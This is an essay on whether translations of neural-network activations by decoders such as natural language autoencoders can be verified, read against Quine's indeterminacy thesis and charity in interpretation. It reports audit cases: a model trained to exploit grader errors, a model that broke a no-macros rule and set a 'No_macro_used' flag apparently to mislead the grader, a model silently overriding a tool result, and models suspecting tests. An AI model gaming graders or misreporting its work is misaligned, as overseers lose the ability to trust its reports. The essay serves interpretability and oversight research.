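# Can translations of a neural network's internal messages be verified as correct?

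## Internal messages, their decoders, and what there is to verify

Neural networks compute with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. One part of a network passes vectors to the next, and networks trained to work together can also pass vectors to one another. Vectors passed in either way are internal messages. People cannot read them, because a single message may hold thousands of unlabeled numbers. A decoder takes an internal message and produces text about it in ordinary language, called a rendering. AI companies now use decoders to study language models, the networks behind chatbots, and especially to look for things that a model's written output leaves out. But a rendering can be fluent and still be wrong, and there is no plain English version of the message to check it against. Deciding what counts as evidence that a rendering is right is partly an engineering problem and partly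 an old philosophical problem about how to translate a language that nobody has translated before.

### A model that answered in Russian

While testing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic found that early checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language for no apparent reason. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* how they investigated this with a new decoder, the natural language autoencoder (NLA).

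In one transcript, the prompt was in English but the model replied in Russian. The prompt contained the word "vodka", but at points before that word, the renderings already described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. The model reads from left to right, so "vodka" could not have affected what it computed at those points. To test whether the word had triggered the Russian reply, the researchers replaced it with "champagne" and ran the prompt again. The model still answered in Russian.

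They then counted the names of languages in the renderings of five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language. In all five, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, well before the model wrote a word in it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the decoder was not just naming languages at random.

Because the references appeared so early and steadily, the team suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data, the example prompts and answers from which a model learns how to respond. Perhaps someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Detecting traces of that language in the English prompts would then help the model predict the answers. The researchers later found training data like this.

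This is decent evidence, because the renderings led to a specific guess about something outside the model, and the guess could easily have been wrong. But the case study ends with the match. Retraining the model without the malformed pairs and checking whether the switching stopped would be a stronger test of whether the data caused the behaviour.

The evidence for the exact wording of the renderings is weaker. A model that learned from the malformed pairs could represent "the user is a native speaker of Russian", "someone translated this text from Russian", "the reply will be in Russian", or some blend that English has no short phrase for. The second is arguably closest to what the pairs teach, since each pair contains a translated prompt. All three include the word "Russian", so counting language names cannot distinguish them, and all three are compatible with the champagne result. The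 differences didn't matter for finding the bad data, but they would matter a good deal to someone who wanted to know what the model represented about the user.

### Activations, layers and agents

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. At each position, each layer combines information from that position and earlier ones and adds the result to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position for a particular input. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers therefore gives 60,000 activations, and a decoder usually reads one or a few of them.

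An NLA's renderings depend on which layer it reads from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. An NLA that read from a layer just before the model's midpoint produced renderings that mentioned this motive. NLAs that read from two-thirds of the way up did not, although their renderings often named particular habits that followed from it. A rendering is about the state at one stage of the computation, so the absence of a topic from it shows little about the other stages.

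The vectors that separate agents exchange come instead from joint training. Researchers give two networks a task in which one sees something the other needs to know, open a channel between them, and reward them for joint success, without prescribing which vector should go with which situation. The code that the pair develops is neuralese. Its theoretical precursor is the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, in which a speaker sees a state of the world and sends a signal, a listener acts on the signal, and both benefit if the act fits the state. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) recalls Lewis's point that a signal's meaning is only the convention the pair settles on.

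We can describe any encoder and decoder that train together as players of such a game. In this fairly exact sense, the early layers of a language model "send" messages to the later ones. If we cut the model at some layer, the layers below the cut have access to the text and produce activations, and the layers above must predict the next token from those activations alone. Training adjusts both halves at once and rewards good predictions. As with the agents, it does not require a given vector to stand for a given thing, only that the upper half can use what the lower half produces.

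The comparison is limited because an agent's message crosses a channel at a definite moment and serves one purpose, while an activation may hold information for the next token, information that only later positions will use, and leftovers that nothing uses. So an activation less clearly communicates one thing that a single sentence could translate.

### Three kinds of decoder

The simplest decoder is a dictionary. Researchers record the vectors that trained agents exchange in a game and the messages that people write to each other in the same game, then pair each vector with the human phrase that is used most similarly. The decoder can only return phrases that people have already used, and the game is small enough for researchers to observe everything that either party might be talking about.

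In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations, which it receives as part of its input. The prompt contains the layer number, placeholder tokens to which they add the activations, and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. Training uses about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle must describe the instructions the other model was given. In others, it must classify a text or predict the words just before or after the point the activations came from. The researchers hope it will then be able to answer other types of questions. In one test, the other model plays Taboo, giving hints toward a secret word that it must never state, and the oracle is given that model's activations and asked directly about the word. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles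 often guess wrong and will usually give an answer even when confidence is low, because nothing in the training taught them to express uncertainty.

The NLA needs no questions and, in its main training stage, no known answers. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and is trained to reproduce the original activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed vector is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable mainly by first training both models on summaries of ordinary text.

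A researcher using an oracle has to think of the question first, and in the Russian case it seems unlikely that anyone would have asked whether the model represented the user as Russian. The question also gives the oracle a hint, so it can produce a plausible yes without reading much from the activation. For that reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to what a verbaliser produces unprompted. However, Denamganaï observes that training shapes the verbaliser's text for the reconstructor, while the actual reader is a human who took no part in that training and never sees the activation.

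### What a rendering can be right or wrong about

A single translation usually mixes several kinds of claims, and different evidence bears on each. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input conversation, truths that the activation determines, and truths about the whole computation that produced the activation. In the Russian case, "the prompt mentions vodka" is a claim about the input text. "This activation encodes something to do with Russian" is a claim about the activation. "The model believes the user is Russian and is preparing to reply in that language" is a claim about what the model is doing, planning or believing.

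Only claims about the input can be checked against the transcript. This check takes little effort and does catch errors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives an example in which the prompt contained only the start of a rhyming couplet about a man and a carrot. The translation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Such fluent falsehoods are called confabulations, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce many of them.

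Before anyone can test claims about the state, they need to define what it means for a list of numbers to "contain" a fact. Under Denamganaï's strict definition, an activation contains a fact if the fact is true of every possible run of the model (any combination of weights, input and computation) that would produce exactly that activation. Suppose that two prompts, one with "vodka" and one with "champagne", led to the identical vector at some later position. The drink could be identified from either transcript but not from the vector, so a decoder that named the right drink would have been right by chance. A rendering can therefore pass the check against the transcript even if the decoder did not read the fact from the state.

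People most want claims about what the model is doing or planning, but the transcript may not be enough to verify them. During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers examined a task whose instructions forbade macros. The model used one anyway and put a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true, in its script. Anyone can verify both facts from the transcript. According to the renderings, the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The renderings may be correct, but a careless model that filled in a flag it expected to need would have produced the same script.

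The error rate for checkable claims may not apply to uncheckable ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it natural to worry that decoders also confabulate in uncheckable claims, but they note that they measured confabulation only in claims about the input text. A decoder might be less accurate about plans and beliefs, because training gives it less information about them, or more accurate, if an activation at a late layer holds more information about the coming output than about the details of the prompt. Denamganaï also tested only claims that can be checked against the conversation, and leaves both possibilities open.

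### How developers use renderings now

As a working rule, Anthropic's researchers read translations for their themes and don't rely on single statements. They trust a specific claim more when it recurs at several positions in a text, and they try to confirm a finding with an independent method before fully believing it. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every position is impractical in transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens.

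One case from the Opus 4.6 audit illustrates both the rule and how much corroboration can establish. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Renderings suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and fallen back on that. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and these supported that account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it outweighed the tool's result. The renderings also contained references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That may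 well be right, but their only evidence about whether the model meant to mislead was the timing of the renderings, since the graphs only showed where 491 came from.

Anthropic also uses NLAs to estimate how often a model suspects that it is being tested. It found signs of suspicion in the renderings for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on its website. A transcript counts if an automated grader finds a sign of suspicion in any of fifty sampled renderings, so these figures do not measure how sure the model was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare one test or condition with another, and acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's actual belief.

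The need for tools that read activations is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain neural networks completely toward work that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Current NLAs can do only part of this monitoring. Anthropic has used them in audits before a model's release but considers them too resource-intensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

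## Radical translation: can all the evidence fit two conflicting translations?

When several readings of an internal message fit every test so far, as in the Russian case, more tests may rule some of them out. But the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that, for human languages, two translators could have all the evidence anyone could ever collect and still give conflicting translations of the same sentence, without either making a mistake. He held that in such a case there would be no fact about which translation was right.

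### A linguist without a dictionary

Quine imagines a linguist translating a language that has no known relatives, no dictionary and no bilingual speakers. He calls this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. But "White" and "Animal" may fit the occasion equally well, and the linguist could wait a long time for someone to volunteer the word in a situation that distinguishes these translations. It is quicker to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether people assent or dissent.

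For that, the linguist must know which answer means yes. If people respond with either "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat a speaker's own remarks back to them and see which word they usually answer with. Speakers tend to agree with what they have just said, so the linguist can guess that this word means yes. If the translation then goes badly, the linguist can drop the guess and start again.

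Quine turns this procedure into a definition. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. A stimulation prompts assent only if the speaker would dissent after some earlier stimulation and then switch to assent when given the new one. Without this requirement, the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence like "Someone is away tracking a giraffe" would include every sight and sound of the day for a speaker who knows about the trip, because that speaker would assent whatever is going on nearby. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way, with "assent" and "dissent" exchanged, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of the two classes.

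The stimulations are patterns of light on the eye, lasting up to some fixed number of seconds. Quine uses these patterns rather than the rabbits themselves because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. He writes that looking deep into the speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible. He wants to study the usage that a community teaches its members, not the neural wiring that produces it in one speaker.

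Even "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match only roughly in stimulus meaning. Suppose a long-winged fly lives around rabbits, and the locals know this but the linguist does not. A glimpse of the fly beside something moving in the grass would prompt the locals to assent but leave the linguist unsure. Quine thinks no experiment could determine whether the fly's link to rabbits is part of what "gavagai" means or something the locals know about rabbits. With "Bachelor", assent depends almost entirely on stored knowledge, since a face prompts assent only from people who know the man. Stimulus meaning is therefore a reasonable guide only for what Quine calls observation sentences, on which speakers who see the same thing agree. It also lets the linguist identify a few logical words. For example, a construction that turns assent into dissent, and dissent into assent, works as "not".

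### Guessing at words

Most sentences do not depend on what is in view at the time. To translate them, the linguist in Quine's *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* (1987) cuts sentences into recurring segments, treats these as words, and pairs them with English words in ways that the observation sentences suggest. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together with some rules of grammar, they make up a translation manual, which assigns an English sentence to every sentence of the language, including infinitely many that nobody has uttered.

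Analytical hypotheses go beyond the data, starting with the first word. As a whole sentence, "Gavagai" has about the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit". But the word "gavagai" could be true of rabbits, brief temporal stages of rabbits, or undetached parts of rabbits. It could also name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so anyone who points at one points at them all.

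Counting doesn't settle whether "gavagai" means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, even though one rabbit has many parts, because the linguist also has to translate the words for counting. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Christopher Hookway, in which Spanish words stand in for the unknown language. The speakers say "Dos gavagai" when they see two rabbits. One manual translates "dos" as "there are two" and "gavagai" as "rabbits". A rival manual translates "dos" as "there are two animals which are composed of" and "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit parts". The rival's full translation, "There are two animals which are composed of undetached rabbit parts", is true in exactly the same situations as "There are two rabbits".

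Quine also gave a real example, from Japanese. The phrase for "five oxen" consists of a numeral, a classifier, and a word for the animal. On one account, the animal word means "ox", and the classifier adapts the numeral for counting animals. On another, the animal word means "cattle", a mass noun like "water", and the classifier works like "head of" in "five head of cattle". On both accounts, the whole phrase means "five oxen". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his verdict that between the two accounts "there is no question of right and wrong".

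### Remapping every referent

Parts and stages provide only a few rival translations. In "Ontological Relativity", from 1968, Quine used proxy functions to produce many more. A proxy function assigns every object a proxy, and no two objects share one. The translator reinterprets every name as referring to the proxy of its old referent, and every predicate as true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

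Suppose a language has three names, "ari", "bo" and "cy", and two predicates, "dorm" and "kas". Let Ann's proxy be Ben, Ben's proxy be Cal, and Cal's proxy be Ann. Each person is the "original" of their proxy, so Ben's original is Ann.

| Expression | Ordinary manual | Rival manual |
|---|---|---|
| ari | Ann | Ben |
| bo | Ben | Cal |
| cy | Cal | Ann |
| dorm | is asleep | has an original who is asleep |
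| kas | is taller than | has an original who is taller than the original of |

Suppose that only Ann is asleep, and that Ben is taller than Ann, who is taller than Cal. "Ari dorm" means "Ann is asleep" on the ordinary manual and "Ben has an original who is asleep" on the rival. Both are true, because Ben's original is Ann. "Bo dorm" is false on both manuals, because Ben, who is Cal's original, is awake. "Bo kas ari" means "Ben is taller than Ann" on the ordinary manual and "Cal's original is taller than Ben's original" on the rival. Both are true, because those originals are Ben and Ann. The language has twelve simple sentences like these, three with "dorm" and nine with "kas", and each has the same truth value on both manuals. "Not", "and" and "or" preserve the agreement because they depend only on the truth values of the parts. "Everyone" and "someone" preserve it because each person is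 the proxy of exactly one person.

Let *f* be the proxy function. A name that referred to *a* now refers to *f*(*a*), and a predicate *F* becomes *F*′, which is true of *f*(*x*) exactly when *F* is true of *x*. So for any *F* and *a*, *F*′ is true of *f*(*a*) exactly when *F* is true of *a*.

The two manuals agree no matter who is asleep. When Ann wakes up, "ari dorm" becomes false on both, so further observation cannot show which is correct. If the translator had changed only the names, "ari dorm" would mean "Ben is asleep", and looking at Ben would refute the manual. There are six ways to assign three people to one another as proxies, and one leaves everyone in place. This language therefore has five rival manuals that fit the observations equally well, and a language with ten objects would have 3,628,799.

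### From rival manuals to no fact of the matter

Quine's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only behaviour in observable circumstances is evidence for a translation.
2. Conflicting manuals can fit all of that behaviour, actual and possible.
3. Nothing beyond the possible evidence makes one of these manuals right.

So no fact makes one manual right and the others wrong. This is indeterminacy, a stronger claim than underdetermination. We may never have enough evidence to know how many rabbits crossed a given field on one day in the year 900, but there was some number. According to Quine, there is no such hidden answer about what "gavagai" means. For him, there is a fact of the matter only where some physical difference would make one manual right and another wrong.

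Quine himself points out that his examples support only part of his conclusion. "Gavagai", the Japanese classifiers and the proxy functions all concern words, and they leave the translation of whole sentences unchanged. His main thesis is that two translation manuals could disagree about whole sentences, and he writes of it, "this I despair of documenting". He says that radical translation is nearly a miracle and that nobody is going to do it twice for the same language. Here he relies on the radical translator having very little evidence.

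This gap is large for decoders, because their translations are sentences. The proof about proxies shows that the truth values of sentences don't determine what their words refer to. It does not show that "the user is Russian" and "someone translated this text from Russian" could both fit all the evidence. In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom (1995) reviewed the debate and found no good argument for or against the thesis about sentences. He thinks the indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and probably not very high.

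### Is behaviour the only evidence?

Quine defends the restriction to behaviour by pointing to how people learn to talk. A child watches other people speak, tries it, and gets approval or correction. The community counts the child as a competent speaker if the child's speech passes these checks, whatever goes on in the child's mind between them. Quine concludes that linguists have to be behaviourists, though psychologists can choose whether to be.

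Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's criteria leave out much of the evidence that bears on a translation manual. Bostrom adds that Quine never makes clear what counts as evidence. The linguist in Quine's thought experiment prefers manuals that credit the speakers with sensible beliefs and a grammar simple enough to learn. These are judgements about the speakers' psychology, and Bostrom thinks any evidence at all may bear on them.

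The philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed asking bilinguals, who can say whether two sentences are synonymous or whether one sentence is ambiguous. If no bilingual exists, someone can raise one. Yancey (2000), in *Indeterminacy and Translatability*, replies that this won't work for dead languages, or for beings who communicate by microwave beams in a language that humans cannot learn. Quine thought that even the linguist becoming bilingual would make no real difference. A bilingual who matches sentences by feel is also using a translation manual, and a second bilingual might use a different one. Something similar applies to an NLA, whose verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it reads. That may well make the verbaliser a better translator, but its output is still a translation that someone has to check.

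A more radical alternative is to look inside the speaker. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew every physical fact about him and nothing else. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this physical interpretation. He contrasts it with the behavioural interpretation of Quine and Donald Davidson, who start only from what a person says and does. For AI he adds a third kind, computational interpretation, which starts from the algorithm a system runs, the states it is in, and relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network this includes the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

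Lewis admitted that nobody could have all that knowledge of Karl. But researchers can have nearly all of it about an AI system, as Chalmers points out, and they can find out what the system would do under other conditions. He thinks an interpreter also needs a theory of what gives a state its content, and he says theories based on how a system uses a state often leave many indeterminacies.

Quine's reply is that internal facts exist but help less than people expect. Calvo Garzon quotes later papers in which Quine says that neurology explains mental states, and that descriptions of behaviour only fill in until the neurology is ready. But Quine did not expect the brain to have a separate mechanism for every distinction people can draw in words. Even a complete physical description of the speaker could leave the choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" open. The proxy functions make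 this plausible. Even if we knew the position of every particle in Ann, Ben, Cal and everyone who talks about them, the two manuals would still agree on every sentence.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks that looking inside would settle reference at once, but it gives no reason to ignore the inside. Quine's original reason for ignoring everything past the eye does not apply to internal messages. He wanted to describe a shared practice that people teach one another in public. No community taught the layers of a language model how to use activations. Training adjusted the weights directly, and interpreters of a network want to understand the private wiring that Quine set aside. So even if he is right about human speech, the first premise is false for internal messages. The argument needs a weaker premise that counts all the computational facts as evidence, and it then has to show that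 conflicting translations fit those facts too.

### Can grammar exclude the rabbit parts?

In his 1975 paper *Identity and Predication*, the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that the rival translations fail even on Quine's own terms. In one of his examples, which Calvo Garzon works through, speakers assent to "Blanco gavagai?" when they see a white rabbit. If "blanco" means "white" and "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", they should also assent when they see a brown rabbit with one white leg, because the leg is a white undetached rabbit part. They don't, because their assent depends on how the white is distributed within the boundaries of a single rabbit. For Evans, the whole point of saying that a word applies to rabbits is to explain patterns like this.

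A defender of the rival manual can adjust "blanco" as well. Translating it as "part of a white rabbit" works for rabbits but not for white paper. "Part of a white thing" covers paper too, but it brings back the problem with the brown rabbit, since a claw on its white leg is part of a white thing. Hookway therefore translates "blanco" as "part of a white animal" when it occurs with "gavagai" and as "white" everywhere else. Calvo Garzon corrects "animal" to "rabbit", because otherwise the speakers would have to assent when they see a white cow.

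Evans also raised a harder case, a rabbit that is partly red and partly green. The rival manual seems to require a single part that is both colours. Calvo Garzon avoids this by adding clauses that make the sentence about a part of a rabbit that has a red part and a green part.

The repaired manual fits the behaviour, but it needs special clauses that the ordinary manual doesn't. Those clauses may be a reason to think it false, or only a reason not to use it. Evans held that a theory of meaning should mirror the competence that speakers acquire. Someone who had learned a separate rule for white rabbits would have a different competence from someone who had learned one rule for white things. It is hard to find out which rule a human speaker has learned, but in a network researchers can at least look for a single mechanism that handles both white rabbits and white paper. Finding one would count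 against the repaired manual.

Evans's examples do not count against translations that use proxy functions. A proxy manual translates "blanco" as "proxy of a white thing" wherever it occurs, with no special clauses. The white leg's proxy counts as "blanco" and the brown rabbit's proxy does not, so the manual fits the speakers' answers. The only remaining objection is that the manual adds the same unnecessary reference to proxies to every phrase.

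Greimann (2021), in *Quine's Proxy-Function Argument for the Indeterminacy of Reference and Frege's Caesar Problem*, nevertheless calls the argument a non sequitur and denies that it establishes the alternative interpretations. The argument can be resisted, because it works only if nothing besides the truth values of sentences helps to fix what a word refers to. Someone who thinks that "ari" stands for Ann because Ann is causally linked to the use of the name will say that the rival manual gets this link wrong.

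### Is there a hidden fact?

In the late 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had only described a problem common to all science. Evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, yet physicists still suppose that one of the theories that fit may be true, and Chomsky saw no reason to treat translation differently. If he is right, Quine has shown that the evidence doesn't settle which translation is correct (underdetermination), but not that there is no fact about which is correct (indeterminacy).

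Quine gives two answers. The simpler one is that physical theories are about a world beyond our observations, whereas a translation manual can be right or wrong only about the speakers' verbal behaviour. This assumes what Chomsky disputes, since he thinks a theory of a language is about something in the speaker's mind. Quine's better answer is that even if we had settled on one complete theory of nature out of all those that fit the observations, the choice between manuals would still be open, so it must be additional to the choice of theory.

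A complete theory of nature includes a complete theory of the speaker, which might favor one of the two translation manuals. Suppose it describes one state that handles whole animals and another that handles their parts, and only the first is involved when the speaker says "gavagai". The two manuals then no longer look equal. If the theory describes no such states, Quine's view that the choice remains open is much stronger. So at least part of the disagreement between Quine and Chomsky depends on what is inside the speaker, which neither of them could examine. Researchers can examine the inside of a network, but they still have to say what makes a state one that "handles whole animals".

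In a 1987 paper, the philosopher John Searle argued that he knows he means rabbits, and not rabbit stages or rabbit parts, when he says "rabbit". He concluded that if behaviourism implies there is no difference between these meanings, behaviourism is false. Quine accepted that his thesis follows from his behaviourism but did not find the result absurd. A defender of Quine can add that Searle's report of what he means is also in English, so a proxy function reinterprets it along with everything else. Many people will still find Searle's claim to know what he means more certain than any of Quine's premises.

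Searle's argument is of little use for interpreting a network, however. If it succeeds, there is a fact about what Searle means, and Searle has access to it. Nobody can take up the point of view of an activation, and although a language model can answer questions about what it means, its answers are also outputs to interpret. If something like Searle's argument did apply to a network, the right translation would exist, but the interpreter would still have to find it from the outside. The problem would then be underdetermination, as Chomsky thought.

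### When the native is a network

Quine's definition of stimulus meaning depends on what a speaker would say under every possible stimulation. The linguist can try very few of these, and each trial changes the speaker, who remembers it. A network with fixed weights has no memory of earlier trials once someone resets it. Researchers can run a prompt, change one word and run it again, as they did with "vodka" and "champagne", so they can observe what the network would have done with a different word. Like the linguist, they still have to generalise from samples, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts of just ten tokens.

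The problem of the rabbit and the fly remains too. Resetting a network removes whatever it has recently read, but training puts knowledge of words and knowledge of the world into the same weights. Suppose an activation pattern occurs when a user is Russian, and also when a prompt merely contains a patronymic such as "Ivanovich". It is unclear whether the patronymic is part of what the pattern represents or something the model has learned about Russians. Quine wrote that a speaker's dispositions contain worldly knowledge "in a solution which there is no precipitating", and the two kinds of knowledge seem just as inseparable in a network's weights.

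In other respects a network is harder to translate than Quine's speakers. Quine's linguist can ask a speaker "Gavagai?" and wait for a yes, but interpreters of a network have to work from the inputs that produce an activation and its later effects. The exact vector may never occur again, so they must also decide which vectors to treat as the same message, while the linguist can usually hear that two people have said the same word. A language model's inputs are also often only text, so there are no shared surroundings, such as a rabbit in view, to help interpret a message.

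How much of Quine's problem remains depends on which translations are being compared. "Gavagai" might mean "Lo, food", "Let's go hunting" or, if people believe that rabbits announce storms, "There will be a storm tonight". These translations lead to different predictions, which the linguist can test by asking again after a large meal or after changing the speakers' minds about storms. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" lead to the same predictions once the linguist has adjusted the rest of the translation manual.

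The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has used this difference to argue that "gavagai" poses no real empirical problem. He supposes that some symbol in the speaker's brain becomes active when the speaker says "gavagai". With enough observations, we can tell whether the symbol's activity predicts rabbits or storms better. If no experiment in any environment the speakers would ever meet could distinguish "a rabbit is there" from "an undetached rabbit part is there", Armstrong counts the two as synonymous. An experiment in a bizarre new environment might distinguish them, but then we wouldn't know whether the speaker had meant one of them all along or had just extended the word to a new case.

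Quine largely agrees with Armstrong about whole sentences, since the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning, but they disagree about the words. Armstrong suggests looking for other internal variables, one for "part of an animal" and one for "undetached", and checking whether they are active together with the symbol for "gavagai". This is a sensible test. If the variables stayed inactive, that would count against the rabbit-part manual and give a reason to prefer the simpler translation, much as Evans's examples do. It would not refute Quine, because someone first has to translate the other two variables, and a proxy function can reinterpret all three at once.

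Verifying a translation rarely requires answering the question about rabbit parts. People who monitor a model don't need to choose between "the user is Russian" and "the user's proxy has a Russian original", since they would do the same things in either case. But the three readings of the Russian case make different predictions, which researchers could test. They could write one prompt in which a user who grew up in Lyon asks about a story translated from Russian, and another in which a native English speaker asks for a reply in Russian. If the activation pattern appeared only with the translated story, that would favour "someone translated this text from Russian" over "the reply will be in Russian". If it appeared with both, the right translation might be a blend that takes a paragraph to describe. Bostrom distinguishes this looseness in the details, which doesn't make a translation arbitrary,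 from the radical conflict that Quine had in mind.

These tests have to check whether a translation is correct, not just whether it is useful. Quine counts smooth conversation and successful negotiation as signs of a good translation manual. Bostrom imagines a program that translates German perfectly, except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be very useful, because anyone could delete the extra words, but every sentence it produced would be a mistranslation. Similarly, a decoder could preserve all the information in an activation and still describe it incorrectly.

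An interpreter can still often save a translation by changing another assumption. If a pattern that supposedly means "the user is Russian" appears when the user is plainly French, the translation may be wrong, or it may be right and the model mistaken about the user. Quine's linguist faces the same choice whenever speakers seem to say something absurd, and must decide how many strange beliefs to attribute to them to avoid a strange grammar. Quine thought there was no common scale for weighing the two. Researchers can rerun the network to measure how often the pattern appears with French users, but that won't settle how many apparent mistakes they should attribute to the model before rejecting the translation.

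## Charity: what a translator must assume about the system

What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. If someone looks at a sheep and says "ovo", the word may mean "sheep", or it may mean "goat" and the speaker has mistaken the animal. A translator who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but one who starts from nothing knows neither. Hearing "ovo" near more sheep doesn't strictly settle the question, because the speaker could always mistake sheep for goats.

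Translators get around this problem by assuming something about the speaker's beliefs in advance, usually that the speaker is mostly right, rational or like the translator. Philosophers call this assumption charity and disagree about how much of it a translator needs. Decoders for neural networks rely on a similar assumption. This limits verification, because a finished translation can't be used to confirm the assumption it was based on.

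### How much error should a translator allow?

Quine offered only a maxim that if a translation makes people assert something startlingly false, the translation is probably wrong. Suppose a translator reports that a community accepts sentences of the form "p and not p". Quine would say that the translator has misunderstood their word for "and" or "not". Similarly, when an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that they understood the question in two senses. The maxim is about which explanation is more likely, so good evidence that people do hold a strange belief can override it.

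Donald Davidson's 1973 version of charity is stronger. His basic evidence, as quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, is which sentences a speaker accepts as true. The interpreter assumes that most of them are true and looks for meanings that make them so. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is dry, the interpreter concludes that the sentence means "it is raining". Kurt can still be wrong sometimes, but only against a background of true beliefs. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* explains that Davidson later split the assumption into coherence (the speaker is largely rational) and correspondence (the speaker's beliefs are largely true).

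In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity instead. An interpreter who follows it prefers a translation that makes the speaker's errors understandable, even if another translation would attribute fewer errors to the speaker. Daniel Dennett, quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, writes that we should attribute "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Propositional attitudes are states such as believing something is true or wanting it to be true.

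Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, placed six constraints on an interpretation of Karl, the man about whom we know every physical fact:

- Charity: Karl believes what we would have believed with his evidence and training, including our likely mistakes. His basic values are also roughly ours.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to say only what is true in their language, and expect this of each other.
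- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to deceive or to keep a secret.
- Triangle: he has the same beliefs and desires whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis later decided that interpretation also needs a preference for natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he used the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so Karl's behaviour up to now might fit either belief, but Lewis would credit him with believing that emeralds are green. The same preference counts against Quine's proxy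 functions. Being asleep is a more natural property than having "an original who is asleep", because people with the second property share only an arbitrary pairing.

### A straight stick in the river

Suppose that speakers apply the word "tova" to hooks, crooked branches and bent nails, and also to a straight stick standing half under water. The stick looks bent because light changes direction as it leaves the water. Davidson's charity favours translating "tova" as "looks bent", which makes everything the speakers have said true. Grandy's principle favours "bent", which makes them wrong about the stick, but anyone who knew nothing about refraction could make that mistake. Lewis's charity also allows the mistake. Quine's maxim hardly applies, because the mistake isn't startling.

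More evidence can change this. Suppose someone pulls the stick out of the water and the speakers say it was never tova. If "tova" means "looks bent", they are now saying something false, so Davidson's charity also starts to favour "bent". If they say instead that it was tova in the water and no longer is, Davidson's charity still favours "looks bent". A translator who follows Grandy then has to judge whether people in the speakers' position would believe that water bends wood.

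Charity therefore matters most when there is little other evidence, and a decoder that reads one activation has very little.

### What the training of an NLA assumes

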